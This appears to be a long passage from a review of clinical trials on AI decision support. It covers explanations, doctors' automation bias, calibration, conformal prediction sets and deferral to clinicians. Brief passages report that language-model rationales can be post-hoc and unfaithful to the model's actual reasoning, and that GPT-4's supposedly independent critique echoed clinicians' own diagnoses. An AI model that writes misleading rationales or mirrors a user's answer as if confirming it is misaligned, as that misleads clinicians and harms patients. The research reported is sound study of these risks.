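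Some doses are clearly dangerous even when the best dose is unknown. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing a nurse, and gave them invented AI advice. Each physician saw six patients and received unsafe advice for two. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the labels that marked advice as safe or unsafe.

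The physicians said they would stop the AI from giving the treatment in 83% of the unsafe cases, but also in 29% of the safe ones. All the advice came with four kinds of explanation, including a list of the top five factors, so the experiment did not directly compare explained and unexplained advice. Eye tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked at the AI's advice more often when it was unsafe, but did not look at the explanations more often, so they probably recognised an extreme dose from their training. A harder test would use a smaller error, which an explanation might help physicians notice.

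### Insulin doses and shuffled factors

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested both proper and deliberately faulty explanations in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their method extends SHAP by adding separate bars for pairs of inputs. In the sepsis example, lactate would get 8 points, breathing 5, and the combination another 8.

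Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the AI's dose, and then with the AI's dose and an explanation of it, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

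The total improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 units was significant, but the last step, a fall of 0.12 units, was not. Only that step isolates the effect of the explanation. Its size is equivalent to moving one dose in eight a whole unit closer to the panel's, and the clinicians were by then seeing the same cases for the third time. He and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explanations may be essential for the model to work in some settings. Their results support a rise in confidence much more strongly than a rise in accuracy.

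To create the faulty explanations, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions, so a factor could appear with another factor's number. Specialists confirmed that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians saw these explanations with the AI's usual doses and did not know anything was wrong. The benefit of AI help shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were more vulnerable.

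This suggests that clinicians took in the content of the explanations. But the test covered only ten cases, or 80 decisions if all eight clinicians completed it, and the researchers used a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A doctor who noticed the nonsense, sensibly became less confident and still gave a good dose would have scored worse. The test also paired bad explanations with ordinary advice, so it provides little evidence about the more dangerous case of a plausible explanation for a wrong dose.

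Specialists had found that some of the original bars in the proper explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so the researchers added rules to correct them. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, and the rules changed it to a reason to raise the dose. With all the rules applied, the share of items that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

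However, the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that calculated the dose. If the model did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original bar was faithful to the model, and correcting it hid a fault from the clinician. To catch such faults, clinicians need to see where the model departs from medical knowledge.

### What clinicians like

Clinicians often say they like SHAP bars. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular professionals found them intuitive after a short introduction, although one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Another liked them because the top factor was the one they would have guessed, which could reflect confirmation bias. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two alternatives for explaining predictions of which COVID-19 patients need hospital care. Both studies collected only opinions,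 the second from ten clinicians.

Some of these preferences may be more about format than method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another way of scoring inputs, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that participants mostly preferred text to charts.

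## Do written explanations from language models help doctors catch errors?

For almost any case, a language model can write an argument for a diagnosis based on the patient's findings, in terms doctors already use. People may find this easier to follow than charts. In the most favourable trial so far, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. But much of their advantage came from the model being right more often in that format, and there is little sign that the text helped them catch the model's errors.

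### How a model writes an explanation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the text so far, and software picks one. Training makes the result resemble what people write, so a medical explanation sounds like something a doctor would say. Nothing in this procedure compares the explanation with the calculation that led to the diagnosis.

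A model often gives its diagnosis first and then writes reasons for it. For instance, a model that diagnosed pneumonia from a left-right marker could still mention consolidation in the lower left lung, because radiologists usually justify the diagnosis that way.

In chain-of-thought output, the model writes its reasoning before the answer. The reasoning can affect the answer because the model uses everything it has already written to calculate the next token. But the model might have given the same diagnosis even if it had written different steps.

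A language model's written explanation is a further output of the model, and it may have little connection with how the model produced its answer. A Grad-CAM heatmap can be coarse or misleading, but it is computed from the network's activations and gradients.

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can describe the evidence for a diagnosis, which gives the doctor a claim to check against the patient. But a true claim can support a wrong diagnosis, as may have happened when GPT-4V cited asymmetry to justify calling a harmless mole a melanoma.

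A careful reader could in principle use a language model's explanations to catch its errors. A wrong diagnosis usually fits the findings less well, so the model may have to misdescribe them to support it. In an experiment on chest radiographs, radiologists found much less correct information in the explanations of wrong advice than in those of right advice. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations are equally persuasive whether the model is right or wrong, because it writes them from the findings without access to the true diagnosis. The model does work this way, but it doesn't follow that its explanations are equally persuasive.

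### Text against heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 radiographs, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

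The researchers trained a model on sentences from real radiology reports to write the explanations, rather than using a general chatbot. The model wrote each explanation to fit the finding it had already predicted. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Kayser and colleagues distinguish factual correctness from faithfulness and from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is.

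Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Compared with unexplained advice, text did the clearest harm when it was relatively accurate but the AI was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI.

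The researchers recommend combining text with heatmaps. The combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation in what they call "insightful" cases, where a good explanation accompanied correct advice or a poor one accompanied wrong advice. But a doctor can't know in advance which cases are insightful, and in the remaining cases the combination appeared to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Since the displays did about equally well overall, the experiment is weak evidence for adopting the combination.

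Participants liked text explanations best and heatmaps least. They thought the AI was 17% less accurate when it showed heatmaps than when it showed text, although the same classifier made all the predictions. They spent longer on each radiograph with text than without an explanation (42.8 seconds compared with 36.0), so haste alone does not explain their agreement with wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

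Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

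The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. A plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no justification, a ranked list gave the five most likely diagnoses, and a step-by-step answer gave the reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points compared with the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). The study's figures give little support for its conclusion that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors in LLM predictions".

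| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Doctors followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Doctors followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
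| Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step explanations did little to help doctors catch wrong diagnoses. Doctors followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when the explanation was also wrong, compared with 30.6% when they saw only the plain answer. Mistakes in the reasoning didn't make doctors less likely to follow correct diagnoses either. They followed these slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect than when it was correct.

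The whole 7.2-point advantage can be traced to cases where the model was right. Judging by the percentages and the group sizes, doctors followed right diagnoses about 92.4% of the time with step-by-step text and 88.9% with the plain answer. The share of all answers that were correct because the doctor and the model agreed on the right diagnosis was therefore:

step by step: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%

plain answer: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%

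Doctors who saw step-by-step text scored 7.2 points higher than doctors who saw plain answers. About 4.5 of those points reflect the model's higher accuracy, since it got one more diagnosis in 20 right with step-by-step text. The rest reflect doctors' greater willingness to accept right diagnoses. Both groups must have gained about the same number of points from cases the model got wrong. The step-by-step group had only four such cases and the plain-answer group had five, so doctors may have corrected a slightly larger share with step-by-step text, but this made little difference to the result.

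Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the model's accuracy in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a doctor answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step text as with the plain answer, but that could easily be because step-by-step text made doctors more willing to accept correct advice. Second, they compared the formats using only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Doctors' accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step text, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain answer, and step-by-step text had no significant advantage. The percentages suggest that only eight cases qualified, and the model was probably right on nearly all of them, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether explanations help doctors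 catch errors.

The most worrying result was for the ranked list, whose first suggestion doctors followed in 80.0% of cases when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why doctors chose the first item so often, especially since the right diagnosis was second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. The model also erred on different cases in different formats, so some of the gap between formats may come from the cases themselves.

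Step-by-step text may still be worth using. It made radiologists more willing to accept advice from a model that was more accurate than they were, with no obvious harm when the model was wrong. This is a better result than Kayser and colleagues found, perhaps because the radiologists in this trial were specialists, while many of Kayser's participants were students. But the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so even those shown the best format would have done better by copying its answers.

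### Students and persuasive text

Khanna and colleagues compared explained and unexplained advice more directly. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions, each with five possible drugs. For each question, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their answer. About half of the students also saw the model's reasons for its advice. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

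Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the model's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. At the model's actual accuracy, the net gain was about 3.3 points. The gains and losses would cancel out if a model were right 44% of the time, and most useful models would be right more often than that. But explanations also made the students 4.6 percentage points more certain of their answers, even when the model was wrong.

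Even among students who scored well on an initial test and were appropriately unsure of their answers, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. This subgroup result is less reliable than the main comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that competence is enough to protect against a persuasive explanation. The participants were all students, although the paper often calls them "physicians".

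*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group received no explanations, one received correct AI explanations and one received misleading ones. According to EndoAI (2026), each group had 37 students, and the explanations were similar in length and format.

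Misleading explanations significantly lowered students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. When the explanations were misleading, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that for beginners, the benefits of correct explanations do not outweigh the risk of misinformation. That conclusion is too strong, because the balance also depends on how often a tool is wrong, and a trial with groups of 37 could easily miss a modest benefit. No group saw an AI answer without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the persuasive effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer it supported.

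In the dermatology experiment with GPT-4V, lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to Zewe.

### Planted errors and a traffic light

In two trials led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences, researchers planted errors in a chatbot's recommendations to physicians. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

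Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points each. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

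The training evidently did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. How much it helped is unknown because all of them received it. There was also no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for both groups contained serious planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw a "nudge", a cue that steers attention without restricting what people can do.

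The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, shown to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. It gave physicians a second opinion on how likely the recommendation was to be right, but did not explain what might be wrong.

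Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and one of the few significant gains in a trial where physicians faced many wrong recommendations. But the gain is averaged over flawed and sound cases, so physicians may have caught more planted errors, made better use of sound recommendations, or both. Because the two parts of the nudge always appeared together, the trial can't show which one worked.

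The nudge may also work less well on mistakes a model makes on its own. Researchers add a planted error after ChatGPT has written the recommendation, and the three other models have a good chance of noticing it. A case misleading enough to fool ChatGPT may fool the other models too, and the physician could then see a green light on a wrong recommendation.

The models used in all of these trials, including GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, are now outdated. Spitzer's trial used a GPT-4 preview from February 2024, which was already old when the radiologists used it in November 2025. Their age matters most for the overall gains in accuracy, since a newer model would probably be right more often. It matters less for Qazi's first trial, where the researchers chose the errors. Newer models probably also write more convincing explanations, which could make their mistakes harder to catch.

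### Criticism and links to guidelines

A language model can also criticise the doctor's reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the clinician's, list points of agreement and disagreement, and comment on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 70 American clinicians who took part scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone.

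Among clinicians in the trial who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial can't show whether the criticism helped clinicians catch mistakes, because it had no planted errors and no group that received a plain answer.

The criticism was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly separate analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The model had received the clinician's answer before writing its analysis, and that answer apparently influenced what it wrote. A clinician with a wrong diagnosis could therefore mistake the AI's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

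Another approach makes each claim easier to check. In a randomised trial from 2026, 356 clinicians judged AI recommendations for cancer treatment. One display split the recommendation into separate claims and linked each to the guideline behind it. With this display, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, a much larger effect than more traditional explanations had.

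The trial's 7,476 ratings measured trust, not whether clinicians rejected wrong recommendations. The links have an advantage over an ordinary rationale because a doctor can check a claim against the guideline without knowing how the model reached it. But a recommendation can be wrong even if every claim matches the guideline, because the text may leave out something important, just as CORONET's SHAP bars could not show recent chemotherapy.

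## Can a model say when it is unsure, and do doctors use that information?

A written rationale gives reasons for a diagnosis but doesn't show how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Clinicians interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought a tool should warn them when not to trust it. Software can give such warnings, but they depend on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty.

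### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can give two patients the same 50% chance of pneumonia for different reasons. The first patient has a faint shadow that could be an infection or an old scar, and no model could tell which from that radiograph. The second has an unusual chest shape that hardly appears in the training data. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from the case itself, and the second epistemic, meaning more training data could reduce it.

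A doctor might order a CT scan for the first patient, but should disregard the model and perhaps consult a specialist for the second. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that most clinical systems combine both kinds of uncertainty in a single confidence score, so clinicians can mistake a gap in the model's training for a hard case.

### How software calculates confidence

A neural network gives each possible diagnosis a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

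pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for diagnosis i. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Training pushes the probability of the right diagnosis towards 100%, even on cases the network already gets right, so these raw probabilities are often too high for new patients.

Developers can correct this by recalibrating the model on patients it did not train on. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number. Dividing by 2 lowers the 86.7% to 66.5%. The diagnoses stay in the same order, so the tool still gives the same answer.

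An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately and whose outputs they average. If five networks all give a patient a 50% probability, the case is probably ambiguous. If two give 5%, two give 95% and one gives 50%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. A method that needs less computation runs one network many times with random parts switched off, as Dolezal and colleagues did with lung-cancer slides.

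### Measuring calibration

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* argues that health systems should require evidence of calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

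N is the total number of predictions and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions. The first group has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of them are right. The second has 400 with an average confidence of 70%, and 75% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a tool useful. If 10% of patients have a disease, a tool that tells every patient "no disease, 90% confidence" is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence for some patients can also cancel out underconfidence for others. A tool that is 90% confident in every prediction could be right for all men and 80% of women, and its calibration error would be zero if there were equal numbers of each.

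### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar patients

The formula divides 100% among the diagnoses on the model's list, which usually has no entry for "none of these". A model trained on two lung cancers therefore divides 100% between them even if the slide shows a breast tumour. An unfamiliar image can also produce an extreme score if it exaggerates a feature that the network associates with one diagnosis. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that answers can look reliable even for poor images, uncommon lesions and new devices.

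Recalibration does little about this because developers fit the correction to data from familiar patients. Ensembles can help, but networks trained on the same data may learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of diagnoses built to include the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model without retraining.

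The developer first sets aside calibration patients whose diagnoses are known and whose data were not used to train the model. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500. The developer then gives each patient a nonconformity score, often 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model predicted that patient's diagnosis poorly.

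The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the software calculates the score each diagnosis would have if it were correct, and lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration patients have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90, and the developer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 38% (1 − 0.62).

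| | Melanoma | Nevus | Benign keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4% | 91% | 5% | Nevus |
| Patient B | 52% | 43% | 5% | Melanoma, nevus |
| Patient C | 36% | 34% | 30% | Empty |

An empty set usually means that the patient is unlike those the model learned from. If the developer lowers the allowed error rate to 10%, the threshold becomes 0.90 and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. The sets for A and B stay the same, but the set for C now lists all three diagnoses. In general, a lower allowed error rate makes the sets larger and less informative.

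The method works because a tenth patient's score, if the patient comes from the same population, is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. The true diagnosis therefore has an 80% chance of having one of the eight lowest scores, in which case the set includes it. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains that the method assumes only that calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable, with no systematic difference between the two groups.

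### What the promise covers

Conformal prediction guarantees its confidence level only as an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set of two diseases at 95% confidence means the patient has one of them "with 95% probability", but the method does not guarantee this for an individual. If one patient in ten is hard to diagnose, the sets could include the true diagnosis for 59% of those patients and 99% of the others, and the average would still be 95%.

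Short lists, which a busy doctor is most likely to act on, can also include the correct diagnosis less often than lists do overall. If a quarter of patients get a list of every possible diagnosis, those lists are always right, so the others need to be right only 93.3% of the time to reach 95% overall.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage clinicians to rely on sets that are too small. With nine calibration patients and a target of 80%, a hospital that sets its threshold once could easily have a true rate anywhere from 57% to 96%. With 999 patients, the range is about 78% to 82%.

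### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to an AI system that detects and grades prostate cancer (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, 2022). They set separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer so that a low error rate on one could not hide a high error rate on the other. If the prediction set included both benign and cancer, the software flagged the biopsy for a pathologist.

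| Test biopsies | Wrong, AI alone | Wrong, with conformal prediction | Flagged for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners (794) | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Rare tissue types (179) | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

In the first row, the software made fewer errors mainly because it gave no answer for some biopsies and flagged them for a pathologist to review. If the one remaining error was among the AI's original 14, the other 13 were in the flagged group, which means the AI had misclassified about one in 13 of the flagged biopsies.

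Olsson and colleagues set the confidence level at 99.9%, which their calibration set was too small to guarantee. An informative guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration biopsies of each kind, just as one of 90% needs at least nine calibration patients. The researchers had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, enough to guarantee about 99.7% for cancer. The software missed one of 354 cancers, which fits that figure.

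The rare tissue in the second row included 108 benign samples that resemble cancer. The software flagged 106 of them as uncertain and wrongly called the other two cancer. This caution was useful because it avoided most of the AI's false alarms, although the software cleared none of these samples as benign.

Grading was much harder. At 80% confidence, only 37% of cancers received a single, correct grade, and 43% received a list of several grades that included the correct one. Pathologists also often disagree about these grades. For 87 biopsies graded by 23 specialists, the lists at 80% confidence included 83% of the specialists' individual votes, so they reflected the disagreement among experts fairly well.

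The guarantee failed on biopsies from a different scanner or laboratory, where errors exceeded the chosen rate. Olsson and colleagues estimate that a statistical test could detect a new scanner from 49 biopsies, and a new laboratory and scanner together from 10 or 12. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the tool, but the test might also respond to a different mix of patients. In one of the outside sets, only 33% of the biopsies were benign, compared with 56% in the calibration set.

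No pathologist used the output. To estimate the benefit of human review, the researchers assumed that a pathologist would judge the flagged biopsies as accurately as an expert.

### What a doctor can do with a prediction set

In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the prediction set (the model's list of possible diagnoses) contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. Such a list could prompt a doctor to order another test, but a long one will often include the right answer without helping anyone find it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same images, and found that the sets often added unlikely diagnoses.

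A set also leaves out how likely each diagnosis is, which a doctor needs to know. With a calibrated probability, the doctor can weigh the chance of melanoma against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A set that lists "melanoma, nevus" doesn't show whether melanoma is the more likely diagnosis or only just met the threshold for inclusion. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best way to use a set is not fully defined, and that it is unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

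Hospitals may also be unable to add prediction sets to products they already own. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* notes that its method needs the model's underlying probabilities, so it can't be used directly with commercial systems.

### Radiologists and AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists use a model's probabilities. The 227 participants first read about the AI's performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. They then judged chest X-rays from a collection of 324 past patients, with and without the AI's probability for each abnormality, and gave their own probabilities. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

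The main analysis covers two broad groups of findings, one in the lungs and one in the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With AI assistance, the radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale, where the AI was unsure. A radiologist who used the uncertainty well would have given those mid-scale predictions little weight, without becoming less accurate.

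### Combining two estimates

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines the evidence correctly. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist's own estimate for one patient is 30%, and the AI's is 60%. It is easiest to combine them as odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. The base rate has odds of 1/9, the radiologist's estimate 3/7 and the AI's 3/2. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, then

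combined odds = radiologist's odds × (AI's odds / base-rate odds) = 3/7 × (3/2 ÷ 1/9) = 5.8

Odds of 5.8 equal a probability of about 85%. This is higher than either estimate because both are well above 10%, so each is evidence of disease. Averaging the two estimates would give only 45%.

If both estimates are based on the same signs, 85% is too high because it counts those signs twice. In the extreme case, where the radiologist has already taken into account everything the AI detected, the right answer is still 30%.

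The researchers estimated how far radiologists depart from the ideal with a formula that weights the two sources:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's odds / base-rate odds)

An ideal reader with independent evidence would give each a weight of 1. With the estimated weights, the example gives about 48% instead of 85%. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" for this tendency to give the AI too little weight.

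Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, as well as giving the AI's estimate too little weight, radiologists treated it as independent of their own, which can move them in the wrong direction. Too little weight alone can't explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because a small move in the right direction still improves an estimate. Suppose a radiologist sees a clear shadow and estimates 70%, and the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is above the 10% base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate, to 90% if they give both estimates full weight. But if the AI usually gives 60% to patients with a shadow that clear, 30% is much lower than expected and the radiologist should lower their estimate. The researchers estimate that treating the AI's prediction as independent would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and radiologists did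 become less accurate in those assessments.

This explanation comes from the model that best fitted the data, an analysis the researchers did not register in advance. The harm from uncertain predictions is a more direct result of the experiment. But no group saw the AI's diagnosis without a probability, so the experiment can't show whether adding probabilities helped or hurt.

### Who benefited

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 of these radiologists on 15 kinds of finding. With AI assistance, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who benefited.

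Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. They seemed to gain the most when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used different cases for each. A radiologist who misjudges a case by bad luck will probably do better on it the second time, with or without AI, so using the same cases can exaggerate how much AI helps weaker radiologists. Other studies that report larger gains for less skilled readers may have the same problem.

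The size of the AI's error mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', but rose by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, but anyone who gives the AI a modest, constant weight would show a similar pattern. For example, a radiologist who starts near the truth and moves 18% of the way towards a prediction that is off by 90 points adds about 16 points of error.

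Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may gain slightly more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and accuracy without AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap improved more with AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra 0.49 points of improvement in accuracy, close to the average gain of 0.52 points. But the link was not significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, or when the analysis weighted every radiologist equally, so it needs testing in another experiment.

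### Does showing uncertainty help doctors catch errors?

Few experiments test uncertainty displays on their own. In the Johns Hopkins experiment by Prinster and colleagues, for example, the confidence scores were random, so they could not help doctors spot wrong advice.

A limited search found one study from 2025 or 2026 that compared clinicians' work with and without calibrated uncertainty, ranges or prediction sets. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. With an uncertainty display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, their rating of the outlines rose from 3.4 to 3.7, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These results don't show whether the physicians caught more of the model's errors. Faster review and greater trust could mean that the display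 directed their attention well, or that they relied on the model too much.

Qazi's 2026 trial of a traffic-light cue comes closer to measuring how well doctors catch errors because it included planted errors, but its scores combined cases with and without errors.

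## When should an uncertain case go to a clinician?

With a confidence score, the clinician decides how much weight to give the AI's advice. Deferral automates that choice. The software answers when it is likely to be right and leaves the other cases to a clinician. Some systems act on high-confidence cases without a human reading them. Others leave every decision to the clinician but hide advice that is likely to be wrong.

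### Two rules for deferring

The simple rule is to defer a case to a clinician whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the cases the model handles but gives clinicians more work. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the software defers the 200 where the model is least confident. The model is right on 97% of the remaining 800 cases, compared with 62% of the deferred ones.

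| Who decides the 200 uncertain cases | Correct on the 800 | Correct on the 200 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 776 | 124 | 900 |
| Clinicians who are 85% accurate on them | 776 | 170 | 946 |
| Clinicians who are 60% accurate on them | 776 | 120 | 896 |

Deferral helps only if clinicians are right on more than 62% of these cases. Their accuracy on ordinary patients is a poor guide, because an image too blurred for the model may also be too blurred for a radiologist.

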